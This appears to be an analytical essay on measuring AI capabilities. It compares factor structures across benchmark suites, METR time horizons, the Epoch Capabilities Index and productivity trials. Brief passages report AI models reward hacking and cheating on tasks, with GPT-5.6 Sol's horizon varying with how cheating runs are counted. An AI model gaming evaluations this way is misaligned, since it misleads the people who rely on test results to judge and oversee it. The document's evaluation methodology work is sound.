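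### What a replication would require

A shared name such as "reasoning" does not make two factors the same. One way to compare them is to include some of the same tests in both suites and check whether these have the same loadings. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe a similar requirement for comparing groups of test-takers, called metric invariance. The usual measure of similarity is Tucker's congruence coefficient, which *semanticfa* (2026) traces back to Cyril Burt in 1948. If the shared tests have loadings a₁, a₂, … in one suite and b₁, b₂, … in the other, it is

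φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²).

*Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) follows the convention that a value above 0.95 means the factors are equivalent and a value from 0.85 to 0.95 means they are fairly similar. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reports that random halves of one sample of people reach about 0.98 on personality questionnaires.

The congruence coefficient (φ) is a poor test for a general factor, because any two factors with high positive loadings on every test will count as equivalent. Suppose four shared tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in one suite and the reverse order in the other. Then Σaᵢbᵢ = 2.20 and both sums of squares are 2.30, so φ = 0.957. The factors count as equivalent even though the test with the highest loading in one suite has the lowest in the other.

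For the smaller factors, the risk is that the matching procedure makes them look more similar than they are. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that pairing each factor with its closest counterpart biases φ upward, and recommends shuffling the item labels many times to see how often chance produces a φ at least as high. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) notes that researchers often rotate one solution towards the other before comparing them, which can hide real differences. With six factors, such a rotation has 15 adjustable parameters.

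No one seems to have published a congruence test between two separate capability suites. Maimon and colleagues used the congruence coefficient only within their own data. When they analysed the same scores with principal components instead of factor analysis, the matched dimensions had coefficients from 0.29 to 0.93, so even a change of technique altered most of them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) applied the coefficient to models' self-reported traits rather than their capabilities. Five factors matched well across halves of the data, but leaving out OpenAI's four models lowered the worst match to 0.61, which suggests that a match can depend on which models are included.

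The three-factor and eight-factor studies share several tests, so their factors can be roughly compared. The table gives each shared test's highest loading in each study.

| Test | Burnell and colleagues | Maimon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | Comprehension, 0.91 | Long documents, 0.86 |
| CNN/DailyMail (summaries) | Comprehension, 0.85 | Long documents, 0.81 |
| QuAC (questions on a text) | Comprehension, 0.60 | Long documents, 0.80 |
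| OpenbookQA (science) | Comprehension, 0.80 | Specialist knowledge, 0.68 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | Comprehension, 0.72 | Specialist knowledge, 0.84 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Reasoning, 0.96 | Specialist knowledge, 0.46 |
| MATH | Reasoning, 0.86 | Precision, 0.49 |
| BBQ (bias) | Reasoning, 1.01 | Entailment and bias, 0.73 |

The comprehension factor holds up fairly well. It splits into smaller groups, but summaries and questions about a text stay together. The reasoning factor does not hold up. BBQ and GSM8K had a correlation of 0.97 in the earlier study but load mainly on different factors in the later one. On the precision factor, BBQ has a negative loading (−0.29) and GSM8K a positive one (0.39). This would be expected if the 0.97 correlation came mostly from two unusually strong models, though different prompts and scoring could also have contributed.

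Researchers can also test replication by prediction, even when the suites share no tests. If factors from one suite capture something general, they should predict scores on another. Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose work Kearns and Zhu both describe, ran a partial version of this test by using principal components of benchmark scores to predict performance on other tasks, including some that require a model to act as an agent. Kearns objects that the main component was again a proxy for model size. If so, the predictions show that larger models do better on many tasks, but not that those tasks draw on the same abilities.

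Psychologists have done a more direct test with people. In a 2004 study by Johnson and colleagues, cited by Krakauer, people's scores on general factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95. The same study would be easy to run on language models, which can take any number of tests. Researchers would give the same models two suites with no tests in common and compare the general factors, using models of similar age and size so that differences in age or size could not produce the agreement. A high correlation would show that the general factor does not depend on the suite, but it would still fit Thomson's model, because two broad suites that sample most of the same elements would also agree.

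## Time horizons estimated on separate task suites

A general factor has no natural unit, so two task suites can rank models the same way without agreeing on how much of the factor each model has. Time horizons are measured in minutes and hours, so estimates from separate suites can be compared on the length of a model's horizon as well as on how fast horizons grow. So far, the estimates have agreed fairly well on growth rate but poorly on length.

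### From task times to a horizon

METR's human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They do each task as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI model. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the human time is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, or 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70.

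Next, the AI model attempts each task in six separate runs, within time and token limits. A program scores the runs. According to METR, staff then review suspicious ones for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. With t for a task's human time and h for the model's horizon, the chance of success is

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

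where σ is the same function as in the Rasch model and β is a slope that shows how strongly success depends on length. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The average slope on METR's 2025 suite was about 0.6. Take a model with a one-hour horizon and a four-hour task. Four hours is two doublings longer than one, so P = σ(−1.2) = 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. This requires a task ln 4/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, which is about 12 minutes.

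The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so the two do not independently check each other. One of the measure's main authors made this point in a list of its limitations for METR. Better performance on very long tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon, because the two ends of the curve cannot be fitted separately.

Long tasks may be hard simply because they have more steps that can go wrong. If a model with a one-hour horizon failed at a constant rate per minute of human time, its chance of completing a four-hour task would be 0.5⁴, or 6%, instead of the 23% given by METR's flatter curve. That curve does not rule out this explanation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce it exactly, as long as the slope is at most 0.69. Zhao also gave two open models the same synthetic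 task at two lengths. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. Length can therefore make each step harder as well as add steps, and a time horizon does not separate these effects.

Repeated runs confirm what GPT-5's results suggested, that a model's success depends heavily on which task of a given length it gets. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent given a task's length. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. With a slope of 0.6, it would be nearly seven times shorter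 if all tasks of a given length were equally hard.

### Growth rates and levels

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*). In July 2025 it had used published scores to estimate horizons in other fields (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*). The table compares these estimates with the SWE-bench check from the original paper by Kwa and colleagues and with press reports of the November 2026 suite. Levels in minutes are for 50% success. The last column converts each doubling time into a yearly growth factor.

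| Suite | Human times | Level | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 suite | Mostly timed attempts | GPT-5: 138 minutes | 196 days since 2019 | 3.6× |
| | | | 165 days since 2023 | 4.6× |
| | | | 109 days since 2024 | 10× |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Timed attempts, but mostly estimates for long tasks | GPT-5: 214 minutes | 196 days since 2019 (hybrid) | 3.6× |
| | | | 131 days since 2023 | 6.9× |
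| | | | 89 days since 2024 | 17× |
| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' estimates | – | Under 3 months | Over 16× |
| Science, mathematics and programming | Mixed | 50 to 200 minutes or more in 2025 | 2 to 6 months | 4× to 64× |
| Computer use | Demonstrations and recorded attempts | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | – |
| Self-driving | None (different method) | – | About 20 months | 1.5× |
| METR's November 2026 suite | Timed attempts and estimates | GPT-6 Astra: about a work week | 3.6 months | 10× |

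Time horizons on cybersecurity tasks have grown at similar rates. Sean Peters estimated in 2025 that they doubled about every five months, and the 2026 Lyptus study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months from its own cyber tasks, compared with 4.2 months for METR's data.

Doubling times make these rates look closer than they are. Doubling every two months means 64-fold growth in a year, while doubling every six months means only fourfold growth. Doubling times of 4.2 and 5.7 months lead to 53-fold and 19-fold growth over two years. The starting date matters as much as the suite. On METR's 2025 tasks, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend begins in 2019 and 109 days if it begins in 2024. The Lyptus figure of 5.7 months is about 173 days, which is close to METR's long-run trend but much slower than the 89 to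 109 days METR found for the period since 2024. This comparison is rough because the end dates also differ.

The levels differ much more. In early 2025, horizons on OSWorld and WebArena, two tests of operating a computer through its screen or a browser, were roughly 50 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be part of the reason, since OSWorld's builders traced 75% of the failures they examined to them. They may not explain the gap on WebArena, where models can read the text of the page. METR describes computer use as about two years behind the other fields. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each.

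Self-driving progressed far more slowly, with a doubling time of 20 months. METR used a different method for Tesla's system because the average time between failures is already meaningful for a car. This makes an exact comparison with the other rows difficult, but small differences in method can't explain the gap between 20 months and four.

Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on the newest suite, close to the 109 days that METR's original tasks gave for the period since 2024. According to Newsroom America, models did worse than people on one of the added judgment tasks, which involved scoring philosophical arguments.

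### How separate the suites are

The exact match between the 196-day doubling times in METR's two releases is weak evidence. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so both trends use the same old horizons for these models, which fix the early end of each line. In the period since 2023, for which each suite has its own data, growth was about 20% faster on the new tasks.

The suites also share most of their tasks. METR dropped 15 of the original 170, kept 155 and added 73. It changed the definition or the human completion time of 53 of the tasks it kept and left the other 102 unchanged. A flaw in any of those 102 could affect both results.

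Despite this overlap, the horizons of individual models changed a lot. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The ratio between the two grew from 26 to 61, so the choice of tasks can affect the measured growth in horizons as well as their level. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

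Changing the software that runs the tests had less effect. METR tested five models on the original tasks with both its old system and its new one. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, but every change was within the uncertainty of the estimates. On the new suite, three models had nearly identical horizons with both systems.

The July 2025 comparison used different tasks, but part of its method came from METR's own suite. Many benchmarks publish only one overall score per model, which is not enough to determine both a horizon and a slope. For those benchmarks, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score.

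This assumption affects the growth rate. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks, and the best score rises from 62% to 89% in a year. With an assumed slope of 0.6, the horizon grows from 2 hours to 16, which is three doublings, or one every four months. If the true slope is 1.2, it grows from 1.7 hours to 6.5, which is just under two doublings, or one about every six months. METR saw this effect with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with a much steeper slope. When METR reduced the data to overall scores, horizons appeared to grow faster than in the full data.

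METR still wanted task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena. Without them, the similar growth rate for computer use depends on a slope taken from software tasks. The 40- to 100-fold gap in time horizon depends less on that slope if a benchmark's tasks are about as long as the horizon, but METR warns that horizon estimates far from the typical task length can have large errors.

Some of the human times in that comparison also came from the same source. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on questions from the MATH benchmark. He also estimated times for the AIME mathematics contest, which gives students 180 minutes for 15 questions. He assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives estimates of about 5 to 24 minutes per question.

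METR then adjusted for the chance that a person would get the question right, which it set at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. For OSWorld, it made this adjustment by dividing the time by the success rate. The same calculation turns the last AIME question's 24 minutes into about four hours. METR did not make this adjustment for its own software tasks, so the similarity between the mathematics and software horizons depends partly on how it chose to count human failures.

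The benchmarks also overlap in which models they tested and who ran those models. They mostly tested models from the same few companies, so anything that generally improved a new release would show up in several rows of the table. On its own tasks, METR gave models enough computation for their performance to level off, whereas public leaderboards combine results from different tools and budgets. If newer entries also had larger budgets, that would account for some of the growth.

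### What human times measure, and how few long ones there are

METR's human times are for a capable person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer, while SWE-bench's annotators estimated how long an engineer who knew the code would take. This difference can change the growth rate of time horizons as well as their level. Suppose a newcomer needs 20 extra minutes to get oriented on every task. Tasks that take an insider between 5 minutes and 4 hours then take a newcomer between 25 minutes and 4 hours 20 minutes, so the range shrinks from 5.6 doublings to 3.4. If AI models took the same number of months to progress from the shortest of these tasks to the longest, their doubling time would be about 1.7 times as long when measured in newcomers' times. This difference could therefore explain much of the unusually fast growth on SWE-bench.

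Other conventions have smaller effects. METR's author notes that using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the human times by about 25%. Faster professionals would lower them. METR also disregards failed human attempts, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

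Measured human times are scarcest for long tasks. In the 2025 suite, METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 tasks that take at least eight hours. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 such tasks, but only 5 have measured times. Across the suite's 228 tasks, the human time for 29% is an expert's estimate or something similar.

If experts systematically misjudge long tasks, the effect on the long-run trend is small. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest ones take half as long as the experts think, the true span is 12.3 doublings, and the doubling time is 8% longer. The same error matters more over a shorter period. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons in the new suite rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. One fewer doubling would make the doubling time 18% longer. METR's author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing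 out that such errors could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

The lack of long tasks also makes horizon estimates for the best models very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 5.3 hours on the same suite. The two point estimates imply a doubling time of about two months, but the low end of the interval implies no growth and the high end implies a doubling every three weeks. The comparison is somewhat more precise than this range suggests because some errors affect both models alike, but it is still too imprecise to give a useful growth rate.

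The method of analysis also starts to matter at this stage. According to METR (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it marked all horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. The November 2026 suite was a response to this problem, but the title of the report by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

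### When length does not predict difficulty

A horizon has no clear meaning if longer tasks are not harder for the models. METR excluded benchmarks from its main comparison if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. A slope below 0.25 means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by less than about 1.28.

Questions about videos failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes, but this does not mean the model could do 17 hours of work. To check whether irrelevant footage explained this result, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions with the relevant parts of the video labeled. Success fell by less than one percentage point each time the length of relevant footage doubled, and the data were compatible with no relationship.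 This is probably because a question about an hour of video need not take more steps to answer than one about a minute.

SWE-Lancer is a set of real freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours they take. But price was no better a predictor than video length, and had no significant correlation with the success of OpenAI's o1. METR's author still had no explanation for this result, which is hard to reconcile with how well METR's method works on similar software tasks. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the time humans took predicted the failures of GPT-4 Turbo, but only weakly predicted those of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The few questions a strong model still gets wrong may be hard for reasons other than length, or may have faulty answer keys.

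METR found exponential or faster growth in every field it compared, but except for self-driving, it left out fields where it couldn't use its method. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant work. If that result is typical, many jobs have no meaningful time horizon, whatever the trend on software.

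Task length is an uneven guide to difficulty even within METR's suite, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that they were not just fitting noise, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their curve relating length to difficulty predicted better than METR's straight line on all 12 of their measures. The improvement came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons lie outside METR's original 95% intervals.

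Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After a simple change of scale, these points were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. By assuming a straight line, METR had in effect plotted ability and labelled the axis in minutes. Its chart is therefore a better record of growth in ability on its tasks than of growth in the length of work a model can do.

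Each suite has its own relation between task length and difficulty, so two suites can show different doubling times for the same growth in ability. They can also show the same doubling time by coincidence. When Nguyen and Fithian analysed METR's tasks, the longest took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same relation. The trend in the November 2026 suite depends partly on how length relates to difficulty among tasks that take a person a week.

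### The same slope at different levels

Suppose that ability on suite s rises steadily over time and that horizons follow

log₂ h = aₛ + kₛ × (time),

where aₛ sets the level and kₛ is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time depends only on kₛ. Two suites with the same k and a difference of 5.6 in a will always be about 50-fold apart.

The software and computer-use suites measure different abilities, so both results can be right despite the gap between them. A statement such as "this model has a five-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of work. METR's author gives the extreme example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. GPT-5's horizon, by contrast, changed from 138 to 214 minutes between estimates meant to measure the same thing, which shows how imprecise the estimated level is even for software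 tasks.

Similar growth on several suites makes it unlikely that the exponential trend is peculiar to METR's tasks, although each additional suite adds only a little evidence. If every doubling time from two months to two years were equally plausible beforehand on a logarithmic scale, a suite unrelated to the others would still show a doubling time between two and six months 44% of the time. One more result in that range can therefore raise the odds of a shared trend by a factor of 2.3 at most. A narrower match would be stronger evidence, but only if the estimates covered the same years and each slope came from its benchmark's own data.

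Equal growth rates are also weak evidence that a single ability accounts for the results, since the same rise in spending could be improving separate abilities. In that case, the rates could diverge as soon as one kind of work received less investment.

Comparing how far models fall above or below each trend would provide a stricter test. If one ability governs performance on two suites, a model ahead of the trend on one should usually be ahead on the other, even among models released in the same month, whereas if the suites share only a growth rate, a model's position relative to one trend would not help predict its position relative to the other. When horizon estimates are uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, researchers would need many models and separate human completion times for each suite to distinguish these cases.

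## Comparing capability indices, time horizons and results outside tests

The time horizons compared so far all depend on how long people take to complete tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, without using human times, so METR's way of timing people is unlikely to explain any agreement between the index and METR's horizons. The two agree closely, though much of the agreement comes from both rising with release date. Both match productivity at work much less closely.

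### Building the index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, or discrimination. This is item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model two units above its difficulty scores 88% and a model one unit below scores 27%. On an equally difficult benchmark with a slope of 2, the same models would score 98% and 12%.

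The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models whose scores link their benchmarks. To keep those links reliable, the researchers left out any model with three or fewer scores. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing squared error plus a mild penalty on large values. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI later rescaled the results for the published index.

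Unlike ordinary item response theory, the method would count a benchmark twice if someone split it into two similar halves, even though no model had answered a new question. The choice of benchmarks therefore also determines how much each kind of ability counts.

### How closely the index tracks time horizons

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability index scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation among those remaining models (R² = 0.85). The 18 individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software work much as METR does, predicted horizons worse than guessing their average.

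The fitted relation is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

GPT-5's capability of 2.65 corresponds to a time horizon of 181 minutes, which is between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214 minutes. Doubling the horizon takes a capability gain of ln 2/3.69 = 0.188 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the published scale, so 0.188 units is about 4.5 points. This is close to Epoch AI's rule that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling when the index launched.

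At that time, the index used none of the three sets of tasks behind METR's horizons, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists as RE-Bench (machine learning research), HCAST (longer software tasks) and SWAA (very short computer actions). But both measures cover the same companies' models, and both include a lot of programming.

Release date is a more serious confound. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR's horizons for 19 models beside scores from a re-implementation of the index that uses the companies' own benchmark results. These scores explain 95% of the variation in log horizon, but release date alone explains 93% in the same data.

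Subtracting the time trend from both measures gives a stricter test. Among the 14 models released from o1-preview (September 2024) onward, the deviations from trend on the two measures have a correlation of about 0.8, which is better evidence of a common cause than the 95%. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were ahead of the trend on both measures, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1 were behind on both. Adding the five older models lowers the correlation to about 0.4, which could be due to chance. Three of those five have the same 4-minute horizon but index scores ranging from 85 to 112.

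### Forecasts made before the measurements

A forecast is a harder test than a fitted line, because nobody can adjust it to the result. In February 2026, one forecaster added newer benchmarks to the index and allowed for companies reporting only their best scores. The forecast time horizons were 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex, made before METR published either result on 20 February. Donahue forecast the result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, a month before METR published it. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used an index that Anthropic computes partly from private benchmarks. A comment on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* used only SWE-bench Verified.

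| Model | Basis of forecast | 50% forecast | METR's 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% forecast | METR's 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Extended index and judgment | 8.7 h | 12.0 h (5.3–66) | – | – |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Extended index and judgment | 8.25 h | 5.8 h (3.2–14.3) | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extended index | 11 h | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6) | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Donahue's index scores | 16.4 h | 17.4 h (8.5–55) | 2.7 h | 3.1 h (1.6–6.7) |
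| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's internal index | 40.3 h | as above | 5.5 h | as above |
| Claude Mythos Preview | SWE-bench Verified | 34.4 h | as above | 11 h | as above |

The measured values for Gemini and Mythos come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file. Every 50% forecast falls inside METR's interval, but this test is easy to pass. A straight line through the 14 recent horizons against release date, without any index, gives 11 hours for Mythos, which is also inside the interval.

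The 80% horizons are more informative for Mythos, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Both index forecasts fall inside the 80% interval, but the forecast from a single benchmark falls outside it. Donahue's forecast is very close, but other curves fitted to the same kind of data gave 50% horizons from 7.7 to 27.1 hours. Some of its accuracy may therefore be luck, although Donahue had good reason to choose that curve, because it had the smallest error on models left out of the fit.

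The February forecasts put Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex almost level, whereas METR found a twofold gap. When the forecaster added Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores, the revised index put Codex slightly ahead. This disagreement is weaker evidence against the index than it looks, because METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is fragile. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers the estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few optimisation tasks at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. The 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 and the older GPT-5.2 are also nearly equal, at 70 and 66 minutes.

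The five-point rule predicted Mythos's time horizon poorly. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Opus 4.6 scored about 153 on Anthropic's internal index and Mythos about 161. Under the rule, an eight-point gain should mean 1.6 doublings, which would give Mythos a time horizon of about 36 hours, twice METR's estimate. But these scores were read by eye from a chart, and Donahue put Mythos near 190 on Anthropic's scale. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* also notes that Anthropic at first set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. The result does not refute the rule, because METR's interval reaches 55 hours.

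Newer models are harder to test this way. METR estimated a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. In a reply written from METR's side, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* accepts that METR may soon be unable to tell whether a model's horizon exceeds 200 hours.

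### Lewis's argument about the shared scale

Even accurate forecasts would not show that either scale measures the *size* of a capability gain. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that neither does, because neither is known to have equal steps.

The size of a step on the index depends on the assumed S-shaped (logistic) curve, which treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as a fixed gain in capability. Other curves fit about equally well. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling has an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve. We could not tell from the data whether capability is some stretched version of the index unless every benchmark had a curve of the same shape. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks do.

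Lewis next argues that METR's log horizon is nearly the same measure as the share of tasks a model completes. Because every model attempts the same tasks, a fitted ability adds little to a plain count of successes. He finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six percentage points of score. The range of task lengths explains this figure. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings, a model would have to pass another seventeenth of them, or 6%, each time its horizon doubled.

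The index score rises roughly in a straight line, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. Lewis suggests that this is because the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A child may need minutes for a multiplication that an adult recalls at once, and an adult may need weeks for a problem that a doctoral student solves in an hour, but few people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. On this view, the two measures show the same progress on different scales. They agree on the order of the models but give different pictures of how fast capability grows.

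If the horizon itself were the amount of capability, the 426-minute step from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of AI up to Opus 4.5. This is a good reason not to equate horizon with capability, but it doesn't count against the horizon as a measure of task length. One commenter replied that linear progress on the index and exponential growth in horizons are the same thing in different units, and Lewis accepts this. Another wrote that practically everyone who works on these measures already agrees with Lewis.

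### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

The part of Lewis's argument about 2024 matters most for robustness, because two measures with separate data seem to have detected the same acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. METR had found that the doubling time fell from about seven months to four, which is 1.75 times as fast.

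Lewis thinks both may have changed what they measured at about that time. Suppose knowledge improves by one unit a year and reasoning by two, and neither speeds up. An index that mostly tests knowledge until 2024 and reasoning from then on will show the rate of progress doubling. Many of the index's new benchmarks from 2024 onward test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and companies began to release models trained for such reasoning at the same time. Lewis calculates that these newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, or twice as sharply without the penalty on large slopes.

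METR's suite also combines short and long tasks from different sources. The easiest are 66 SWAA items, and nearly all the rest come from HCAST. Scores start to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where models have completed the short items and begin to succeed on the long ones. Long tasks should show larger differences between models because they require many correct steps. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%.

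Lewis also cites a paradox from METR's analysis. Counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes lowers its time horizon from 12 hours to 9. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, and without them the steeper curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Lewis thinks this suggests that short and long tasks have different slopes. METR has a simpler explanation, which is that models sometimes fail even trivial tasks and a logistic curve doesn't allow for this. The paradox is therefore only weak evidence of a break between the two sets of tasks.

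Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which appeared before Lewis's essay, provides evidence for both sides. It compared trends on four measures and found acceleration on three: the index, METR's log horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as for other models. It found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

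This fits Lewis's account, since WeirdML is a single benchmark that did not change in 2024. Epoch AI suggests a different explanation, that companies have not trained models for WeirdML's setting, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. Epoch AI adds that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and companies can train models more easily. If this explanation is right, the acceleration is real but may be limited to such work.

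Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. He chose the 2024 cut-off himself and looked up some benchmarks' release dates by hand. Older benchmarks may also have low slopes because recent models score near the maximum on them. Steeper slopes on newer benchmarks would not create a false acceleration on their own, because the index estimates each slope and corrects for it. The kind of ability tested would have to change. When a commenter proposed refitting the index using only benchmarks older than the model being scored, Lewis guessed that the acceleration would survive but be slightly weaker.

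The method for detecting acceleration is also prone to false alarms. When Ho and colleagues applied it to simulated data with steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Real acceleration remains plausible, since reasoning models were a change in method. But a switch to reasoning tests could have made both trends steeper, so the index and the horizon don't count as two fully independent pieces of evidence for acceleration.

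### Evidence from work

Productivity studies measure something that people want from AI systems, without relying on a benchmark's scoring rules. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer, although the developers believed AI had sped them up. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* also reports the 19% slowdown.

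Lewis summarises METR's studies over 2025 and 2026 as ranging from a 20% loss in developers' output to a 20% gain, the latter with many caveats. Over the same period, time horizons rose from about one hour to five. Both measures increased, but going from 20% below normal output to 20% above is a 1.5-fold increase, while the horizon grew about fivefold. The comparison is rough, since METR's later results may not come from the same developers or kinds of task.

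One reason for the difference is that work can pass a test without being usable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, no model could reach 50% success by their standard, so no model would have a 50% time horizon.

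The time spent instructing an AI and checking its work also affects whether it speeds up a developer. In an invented example, this takes half as long as doing the task by hand, and the developer does the task by hand if the result is unusable. If the AI passes the tests 60% of the time and half of the passing work is usable, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 times as long as without AI. If the pass rate rises to 80%, it takes 1.1 times as long. On METR's typical curve, that rise corresponds to a time horizon three times as long, but it shortens the average task by only 8%, and the developer is still slower than without AI. An AI can therefore make a large and real gain on a test while still slightly slowing the work of the people who use it.

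Anthropic's own evidence on Mythos shows a similar gap. Donahue reports that the model passed two of three internal tests that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work, but only one of 18 people in an internal survey thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist. The tests measure results such as faster code, whereas a research job also involves choosing problems and noticing mistakes. The survey is weaker evidence than a trial because it records opinions.

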